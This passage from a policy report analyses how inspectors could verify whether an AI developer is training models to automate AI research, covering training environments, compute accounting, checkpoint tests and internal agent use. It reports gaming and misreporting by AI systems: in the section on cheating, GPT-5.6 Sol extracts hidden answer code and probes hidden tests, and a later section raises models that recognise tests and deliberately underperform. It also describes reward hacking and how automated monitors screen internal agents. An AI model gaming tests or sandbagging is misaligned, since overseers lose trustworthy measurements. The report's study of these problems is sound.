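| Starting files | A shop's program as it stood before the repair | A training script, a small model's settings and a fixed set of web text |
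| Tools | Text editor and command line | The same, plus eight AI chips |
| Scoring program | Runs the shop's tests | Trains the model, checks the loss and reads the clock |
| Reward | 1 if every required test passes, otherwise 0 | Higher the sooner the model reaches the target |
| Reference answer | The repair a programmer actually made | The best time so far |

An expert could tell these two apart in minutes. The clearest difference is that the research environment's scoring program has to train another AI model to score an attempt. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) includes a second environment of this kind, where the task is to find a better way to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model for mathematics, and the score is the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

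An environment in the developer's files may still have taught the model nothing. DeepSeek's model attempts each task several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt:

$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ out of $G$. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts to fix a bug succeed, $A_i$ is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all 16 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one mentioned dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. An inspector would need the record of rewards as well as the files to tell which tasks the model learned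 from.

### Why environments are specific evidence

Environments may reveal more than any other part of a training run about what the developer wanted the model to do. Code comes with the rest of the web data a model trains on, but training on an environment is always deliberate. Someone has to write the instruction, build the setting the model works in, and protect the grader against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. One founder told Barber and Denain that this protection takes "many many iterations". Interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and a developer that pays this much presumably wants the model to have the skill.

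The grader also defines the skill precisely. A developer could label an environment "general problem solving", but if the grader measures how fast a model trains, the environment rewards faster training. If another model does the grading, an inspector can read the scoring guide it follows.

The developer can also count the computing it spends on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a typical task would soon cost. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

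$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

If the developer used the task in five runs, the total would be $2,400. This estimate comes from people whose company sells environments and was arguing that developers should pay more for good ones, so they had an interest in a high figure. But an inspector would not have to rely on such estimates, and could use the developer's logs to find how much computing each environment actually used and which skills received the most.

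### How many environments developers use

DeepSeek is one of the few developers that publish counts. V3.2 trained on these agent tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 59% |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | 29% |
| Solving mathematics, logic and data problems with code | 5,908 | 7% |
| Other tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 5% |

AI research does not have its own row, but some of the bugs probably came from machine learning libraries, since programmers keep those on GitHub too.

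Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish comparable counts, so the best clues come from the market. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, although some of the money would go on simulated software. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Environments still cost far less than computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

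Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of that computing. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of its pre-training cost. The Chinese company Xiaomi describes a larger effort in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Each update to its model used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts and 3 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning for the larger version cost $2.6 million, of which 44% went on generating attempts, 43% on updating the weights and 13% on grading. That version has 42 billion active parameters, and Xiaomi pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about $7.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. On H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed and costing $2 an hour each, that would cost about $10.5 million. By this rough estimate, reinforcement learning cost a quarter as much as pre-training.

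An agreement would have to specify which runs count towards such a share. Post-training for *Olmo 3* took about nine days, and the team ran several trials of each stage to find good settings. A developer could leave its research tasks out of the final run and use them in one of the trials, unless inspectors covered the trials too.

Suppliers' invoices would give inspectors a record that the developer does not control. They would be least useful for AI research environments, because developers are likely to build these themselves. The reasons Barber and Denain list for building environments in-house include expertise in AI research, avoiding suppliers' margins and keeping training priorities secret. Some outside supply does exist, however, and Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments that include nanoGPT speedruns.

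No frontier developer appears to have published how many AI research environments it trains on, or what share of its computing they use. Xiaomi presents reinforcement learning as a path to recursive self-improvement, but it sorts its environments into code, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks, which would suit an ordinary commercial product. The stated aim would make an inspector more suspicious of this run than the four categories would. The categories are also broad enough to include AI research tasks, so the inspector would have to open the files to find out whether they do.

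### Would an automated researcher need research environments?

If practice at ordinary programming and mathematics also made a model good at AI research, a developer could build an automated researcher without any research environments, and finding none would give inspectors little reassurance. A direct test would be to train a model only on general tasks and measure its research ability before and after. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on a frontier model.

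Related experiments give conflicting results on how far skills transfer, and none of them measured performance on AI research. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved other agent work, mathematics and general reasoning. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 did better on tool-use tests in environments it had not trained on. But *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environments rose. The variety of training tasks may explain some of the difference, since Xiaomi trained on debugging, command-line work, web development and general tool use together.

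*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) gives some idea of what general models can do. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 machine learning topics, found datasets for them, and wrote a starting program and a grader for each. After automatic checks, 555 working environments remained. In up to 256 attempts at each, GPT-5 improved on the starting program at least once in 360 (65%). This makes it a fairly capable research assistant, but it is not public whether OpenAI had already trained it on similar tasks.

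Cai and colleagues then trained three small open models to imitate about 17,000 of GPT-5's best attempts. They tested the models on two sets of machine learning tasks, MLGym and MLAgentBench, three times each. The average scores were:

| Parameters | MLGym before | MLGym after | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 | 0.973 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
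| 14 billion | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.126 | 0.420 |

On MLGym, the general-purpose models were already close to their final scores, and research practice added only 6–9%. On MLAgentBench, the same practice more than tripled the largest model's score. General training may therefore be enough for some research tasks but fall far short on others. However, there were only three repetitions, and the scores varied a lot between them, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for the largest model's final MLAgentBench score.

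Reinforcement learning on research-like tasks can also make up for a weaker model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a small model trained this way had the best final result on 8 of 12 machine learning contests, in a comparison that included agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The small model's result was the best of 128 attempts after training, so it shows what training can achieve on those contests but not how well the model would do on new ones.

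There is less evidence on whether research practice helps with other work. Cai and colleagues also used a third test, but all three involved machine learning, so they do not show whether the models became better at ordinary programming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports wider benefits from a process that repeatedly selected better research agents by their scores on a mixed set of tasks. None of those tasks involved weather forecasting, yet some of the largest gains came when the agents optimised the core of a physics-based weather model.

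Transfer of this kind would give a commercial developer a reason to use research environments, since its customers might benefit even if they never trained a model. Many customers do train models and would pay for an assistant that did it faster or with fewer chips. One of the 12 contests was to build a program that grades school essays. An inspector might count this task as AI research because the agent trains a model, but a company that sells software to schools could want that skill.

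### What an inspector could measure

The share of environments that involve AI research is the simplest measurement, but it is a poor guide to the developer's priorities because a few research tasks can use much of the computing. Suppose DeepSeek had added 500 research tasks to V3.2's 85,267 agent tasks, making up only 0.6% of the total. If each had used 50 times as much computing as the average existing task, the research tasks would have used 23% of the computing.

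The count should include the chips that score the attempts. Scoring 64 attempts at a research task would cost $1,024 if each one occupied eight chips for an hour at $2 per chip-hour. That is about twice the $480 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for generating the attempts at a typical task. Tests of a shop's software, by contrast, can run on ordinary processors.

Research's share of the computing is harder to manipulate than its share of the environments. A developer could generate thousands of harmless tasks and barely use them, which would lower research's share of the environments but not of the computing. To cut research from 20% of the computing to 10% without dropping any of it, the developer would have to double the computing it uses for reinforcement learning. But it could use the extra computing on tasks that the model always fails, which would not change what the model learned.

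An inspector could correct for this by weighting the computing by how much the rewards varied:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{k\in\text{research}} C_k\,m_k}{\sum_{k} C_k\,m_k}$$

$C_k$ is the computing spent on environment $k$, and $m_k$ is the average absolute value of $A_i$ there. For a task with a success rate of $p$ and a reward of 0 or 1, $m_k$ is approximately $2p(1-p)$. It is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.04 when 2% do, and zero when none do. If the model never solved 250 of the 500 added tasks in the example, and all the other tasks had equal weights, research's share would fall from 23% to 13%. Rewards such as training time would first need to be converted to a common scale. This measure is only a proxy for learning, and no developer is known to publish the figures needed to calculate it.

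Suppose an inspector treats a reward-weighted share above 20% as the warning sign. To apply the likelihood-ratio test, the inspector needs to know what proportion of bids and what proportion of commercial runs exceed 20%. Nobody has published data on either, so the percentages here are illustrative. The calculation again starts from a 5% probability that a run is a bid.

| Assumption | Bids above 20% | Commercial runs above 20% | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bid if above | Probability of a bid if below |
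|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids need research environments; few customers want the skill | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Bids need them; many customers want the skill | 60% | 30% | 2 | 10% | 2.9% |
| General coding practice is enough for most bids; few customers want the skill | 20% | 10% | 2 | 10% | 4.5% |

A ratio of 6 would make this one of the better signs available, though it is far below the 361 needed for 95% confidence. This sign would become weaker as more companies started selling tools for AI research.

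The content of the research environments could be more informative than their share. Cai and colleagues say that their method teaches a model to carry out and refine experiments, but does not directly train it to explore or have original ideas. The nanoGPT speedrun also sets the goal in advance. A developer could train a model to decide what to study by giving it the laboratory's past results, asking it to choose among ten possible experiments, and rewarding it according to how the chosen one turned out. Like experiment logs in the training data, such environments would teach a skill that few customers need. Finding many of them would be stronger evidence of a bid than any number of speedruns, although a company might also use them to train a model that advises researchers who still make the decisions.

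Inspectors would have to read some of the developer's most valuable files to see this. Scher lists high-quality environments among the data that an agreement might try to keep from spreading, because they could help others advance AI. An automated inspector that reported only the shares would keep the files secret, but it would miss the most revealing details unless someone had told it what to look for.

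A developer could also keep the environments out of the inspected run. Cai and colleagues trained their small models on written records of GPT-5's attempts in the 555 environments, not in the environments themselves. Each record was shorter than 32,768 tokens, so the whole set came to less than 560 million tokens. DeepSeek's specialist models also produced training data for the final version of V3.2. If a developer did this with a specialist model for AI research, the final run's records would contain the specialist's transcripts but none of its environments. Inspectors would therefore need the environments of every model that supplied training text, and a developer could still add research environments after the inspectors left.

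## What tests of checkpoints reveal

A developer could delete undeclared research environments from its files after training a model in them, but the skills the model learned there would remain in its weights. An inspector could test for those skills by giving the model research tasks. Testing several checkpoints from the same run would also show roughly when the model acquired them. If research scores jumped during a stage whose declared data contained only customer service dialogues, the inspector would have good reason to ask what else the developer had used.

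The website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty that would give inspectors a right to checkpoints. Under Article IV, states would report every training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP to an international agency before it started. They would hand over checkpoints, including the final model, whenever the agency asked. The agency could order a pause if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", so it would not have to establish the developer's purpose. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. The article would ban runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which took about ten times that much computing. A more permissive agreement could allow such runs under the same checkpoint procedure.

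### Access and elicitation

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that testing another country's models is difficult because the tester must have the right model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the tests must be effective. For the first two difficulties, they suggest confidential computing, the chip feature described earlier, which could also let the verifier confirm that the tested weights are the ones training produced. They think the science of testing is too young to verify many important properties of a model, even with perfect security.

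A developer's public product may be weaker than the weights behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes safeguards that make Claude less effective at requests about frontier model development, such as building a pre-training pipeline. Users can't see these safeguards, so a tester with ordinary access might mistake them for a lack of ability. METR (2026) had better access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version that METR calls "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex for outside testers. An inspector would also need earlier checkpoints and permission to fine-tune them.

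Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance. It includes fine-tuning the model, wording the task, setting how much time and money the model can spend, and building the harness, the program that lets the model use tools. Early checkpoints need the most help. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training can only continue text, so it would fail research tasks that the same weights might manage after a little post-training. To compare successive checkpoints fairly, an inspector would have to give each one the same brief fine-tuning, harness and budget.

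The inspector would also need enough tasks to distinguish a real gain from luck. If a checkpoint solves about half of 50 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx 7\ \text{percentage points}$$

The difference in score between two such checkpoints has a standard error of 10 points, so the inspector could be confident only of gains above about 20 points. With 200 tasks, the inspector could be confident of gains above about 10 points.

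### Tests of AI research

Researchers have built many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list these among others:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce published studies from their code and data | Automatically |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning contests from the website Kaggle | By each contest's own measure and its human rankings |
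| RE-Bench | Solve seven research engineering problems | Automatically, for comparison with human experts under time limits |
| PostTrainBench | Post-train small language models | By the trained models' scores on question-answering tests |
| MLS-Bench | Devise and implement better machine learning methods | Automatically, against results from human experts |
| MLR-Bench | Carry out research on 201 topics from academic workshops | With a language model that follows scoring guides |

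Benchmarks like these can become too easy within a couple of years. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the studies in CORE-Bench in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. Once every new model gets close to full marks, a test cannot show that one checkpoint is better at research than another.

Anthropic avoids this problem with a test that has no maximum score. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup.

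Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. A 52-fold speedup on this test therefore does not mean that Claude can make the training of a frontier model 52 times faster. Anthropic also says that comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative than the figure itself. An inspector could make such comparisons by giving the same code to every checkpoint. But scores rose steeply from one Anthropic model to the next in less than a year, so a high score would not be unusual for a leading commercial developer.

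### How cheating changes a score

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

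Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability of success is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included exploits to find out what was in the hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

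| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes raised the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. An agreement that limited models to a time horizon of 40 hours would have to specify how to count cheating, because this model would pass under one method and fail under the other two.

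METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That is sensible with a cooperative company, but an inspector checking a rival state could not rely on scores the developer supplied.

Even without cheating, a longer time horizon is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An inspector who treated the two as equal progress could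 mistake the easier gain for a suspicious one.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

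### Can models do open-ended research?

A model's judgment matters more to an inspector than its speed at well-defined tasks, because a developer that wanted to remove people from its research would need a model that could choose what to study and recognise a failed approach. Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent's judgment using two machine learning papers that were not yet public. They gave the agent the question behind each paper and asked it to write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agent could not have found the answers online or in its training data, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

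Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The research was poor. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Neither spent half its budget for the model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own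 Codex harness, gave similar results.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Developers have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues add that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of steadily improving measurable results, a model could automate much of the work without being able to write a good paper.

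Anthropic argues for roughly this view, since it considers most progress in AI incremental. In one of its experiments, Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

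Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment directly. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, and had various models suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5 better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

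A test like this would be useful for comparing checkpoints, but inspectors would need their own supply of research records, because the developer could train the model on any records it provided.

A good score on either kind of test may overstate what a model can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models succeed only at much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests, and that the gap between benchmarks and practice is growing. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. But if Naam is right, inspectors who relied on benchmarks would often suspect developers whose models were far from able to take over research.

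### Looking for unexplained gains

An inspector could test whether a checkpoint is more capable than it should be, rather than whether it is dangerously capable. Scher suggests this for an agreement that restricts both computing and research to stop AI from advancing. If independent testers found that a company's models were still improving, at least one of the restrictions would not be working. The method could help when inspectors are allowed to see little of the development itself.

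Without a complete ban, models will improve anyway, and the inspector would have to predict by how much:

$$G=S-\hat{S}(C,D,M)$$

$S$ is the measured score, and $\hat{S}$ is the score the inspector expects from the declared compute $C$, data $D$ and methods $M$. A large positive $G$ might mean that the developer used more compute than it declared, or failed to declare some data or a new method.

A surprisingly high score might also mean that the prediction was wrong. Scher says that researchers have no strong basis for predicting what abilities a given set of inputs will produce, and therefore treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate further. Suppose the scores of honest runs differ from the prediction with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the inspector investigates any run that scores at least 8 points too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the inspector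 will investigate about 2.3% of honest runs, or about 22 of the 950 commercial runs in the earlier example. The method also requires access to the model, so it can't detect a project that is entirely secret.

Mythos Preview shows how hard such gains can be to explain. Anthropic combines many test results into one score, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the score rose by about 8 points in the two months after Opus 4.6. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, it would have risen by 2.6. One possible explanation was a larger or better pre-training run. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the model had taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP, but that was roughly in line with the long-term trend in computing. Outsiders could not settle the question without reliable figures for recent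 models.

An inspector who knew the declared computing could have gone further, as METR did in the study of Anthropic described earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing, staff interviews, and results for unreleased models. On Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use in research, but considered this figure very uncertain.

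Including unreleased models raised the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate of the acceleration, without the newest models, was 1.7 times. Inspectors who tested only public models would therefore have underestimated how quickly the company was advancing.

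The assessment also illustrates why an unexplained gain is weak evidence of a bid. Computing did not explain the acceleration. AI assistance apparently explained most of it, but staff told METR that research was advancing mainly through people working with AI rather than through fully autonomous AI work. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years.

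Even this explanation is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that revealing what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. A government would have the same reason to withhold an innocent explanation from a rival's inspectors.

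### Thresholds in developers' own rules

Leading developers' safety frameworks require stronger precautions once their models reach certain capability thresholds, including in AI research. An agreement could use these thresholds, but they are not simple test scores.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, for several months in a row. METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet this threshold.

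Anthropic also considers both the model's ability and the pace of research. In its July assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and had not dramatically accelerated research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the company's September document on Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, which does not rule out a doubling. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above a doubling.

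In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold without the company recognising it. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of where it stands.

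An inspector cannot apply either company's test of pace to a single checkpoint. To find out whether research has doubled in speed, the inspector needs results from a series of models over many months, and by then the developer may have used the latest model to build its successor. The inspector also needs evidence from inside the organisation to work out how much of the change is due to AI. A limit on test scores would be much quicker to check, but a model can exceed the limit long before it has any large effect on research.

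### Why a low score is only weak reassurance

A model that completes a research task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better harness or more fine-tuning. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart therefore argued in 2024 that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Two years later, Scher still considers an upper bound infeasible.

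Repetition only partly solves the problem. If a model fails all 64 of its attempts at a task, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is given by

$$(1-p)^{64}=0.05,\qquad p\approx4.6\%$$

A developer that made 1,000 attempts and could check them automatically might still get about 46 successes. This limit applies only to the harness and instructions the inspector used, and the developer could have spent months finding better ones.

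Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks before the test, which Scher expects them to do. They could also compare the model with a stronger one. For example, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's AI research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument is reasonable if people have used the stronger model long enough to know its limits. The comparison would not help with a model more capable than any the inspectors had seen, which is the case they would worry about most.

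Models can also recognise that they are in a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and Scher notes that researchers lack methods that stay reliable as models become more aware of testing. A model that recognises a test may deliberately perform below its ability, so a low score may be misleading even if the developer has been honest. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, partly because they think hiding this from capable models is becoming infeasible. Telling them also made it possible to explain exactly what was wanted, which should improve the work of a model that is trying to succeed.

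Better tests would not solve the problem of dual use, because a good enough commercial model passes every test that a model built for research passes. Suppose a model has a 5% probability of being a bid before it is tested, and that 95% of bids and 70% of commercial frontier runs exceed a certain score. A result above that score raises the probability to 6.7%, and a result below it lowers the probability to 0.9%. A low score would therefore be more informative if inspectors could trust it. But if developers held down the scores of enough bids that only 70% exceeded the threshold, the probability would stay at 5% whatever the score.

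Comparing the internal model with the version on sale might be more informative. A company that wanted to make money from its model's research ability would have a reason to let customers use it, whereas a company that wanted the ability mainly for itself might block customers from using it, as Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 partly do. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers, but a company worried about either safety or its competitors would give the same reason. An inspector would still learn from the gap between the two versions that the developer had research abilities it was withholding from customers.

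## How a model's use can change after inspection

An inspector who compared a developer's internal model with the version on sale would learn how they differed on the day of the test. The next day, the developer could lift a restriction, connect the model to new tools or train it further. The developer might not even have decided by then what to do with the model, in which case an inspector could not have found any other purpose during the run.

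### Three paths for one set of weights

Suppose inspectors have checked every record of a run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The developer can now sell the model, train it further on research tasks, or run thousands of copies as research agents. Running a model takes about two operations for each active parameter and token, compared with six for training. For a model with $N$ active parameters that trained on $D$ tokens and then processes $T$ tokens in use, the ratio of the two amounts of computing is

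$$\frac{2NT}{6ND}=\frac{T}{3D}$$

With 33 trillion training tokens, the model would have to process 99 trillion tokens in use to match its pre-training compute. The numbers of users and agents in this table, and their usage, are illustrative assumptions.

| What the developer does | Amount of work | Computing relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the model | 10 million users, 100,000 tokens each per day | 1% a day, equal to pre-training after 99 days |
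| Fine-tunes it on records of research | 560 million tokens | 0.002% |
| Gives it reinforcement learning on research tasks | As much as developers gave recent models in all their post-training | More than 10% (DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025) to about 25% (MiMo-V2.6, 2026) |
| Runs it as research agents | 30,000 agents, 50 tokens a second each | 0.13% a day, 48% after a year |

A little fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's performance. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on roughly 560 million tokens and more than tripled its score on one set of machine learning tasks. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on that many tokens would take little more than 100 chip-hours, so it could be finished in an afternoon.

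The agents would need no training. At 10% of an H100's peak speed, a cautious assumption for inference, about 1,500 chips could generate the text for 30,000 agents. Pre-training the model in three months would take about 3,200 chips at 40% of peak speed. The same cluster could then run about 65,000 agents.

Real research agents cost more than this because they also read a great deal and run experiments. In Anthropic's experiment on training a strong model under a weaker supervisor, the agents used about $18,000 of computing over 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost $16 million a day, whereas 1,500 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $72,000. The prices Anthropic used could also contribute to the difference. The agents' own writing is probably a small part of the total cost and the easiest part to run on a small cluster.

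A developer can also let a model reason longer or give it new tools without changing its weights. Reasoning ten times as long about each problem means paying for ten times as many tokens, but it requires no further training. A coding assistant with permission to start training jobs can run its own experiments. An inspector who later compared the weights with the inspected copy would find them identical.

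### Claude in Anthropic's own research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives the most detailed published figures on a developer's use of its own models for research. The paper covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing. It measures the first with a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop.

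In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's research was in the upper half of the scale, at AL3 or above. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues), while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no area at AL5, where an AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person.

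A person still made the request and could reject the result, so the 26% figure does not mean that Claude was doing a quarter of the research by itself. But a high-level request can leave many decisions to the model, and the number may differ greatly between two tasks at AL4.

In August, about 30,000 agents at any one time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked their actions before they took effect, and the company analysed more than 1 billion of their decisions that month. If the number of agents was steady, each made a decision about every 80 seconds.

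People cannot follow this much activity directly. According to Mint, a separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see no more than about one transcript in a million through this channel.

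Commercial pressure alone could reduce the human role further. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more code. Any developer in this position has a reason to let programs do more of the reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who described a series of steps in AI adoption. On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents and people step in only for exceptions. Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". A company could reach the fourth step by trying to build products faster, without planning an intelligence recursion.

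Many changes in use happen before a model is released, or in models that are never released. According to The Indian Express, METR's data on Anthropic included a model from 2022 that the company never released. Bodkin and colleagues note that laboratories used both Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them publicly. They conclude that rules which apply only at release do not address the risks of automated research. A developer that decides not to release a model still has the weights and can use them or train them further.

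### What an outsider could check

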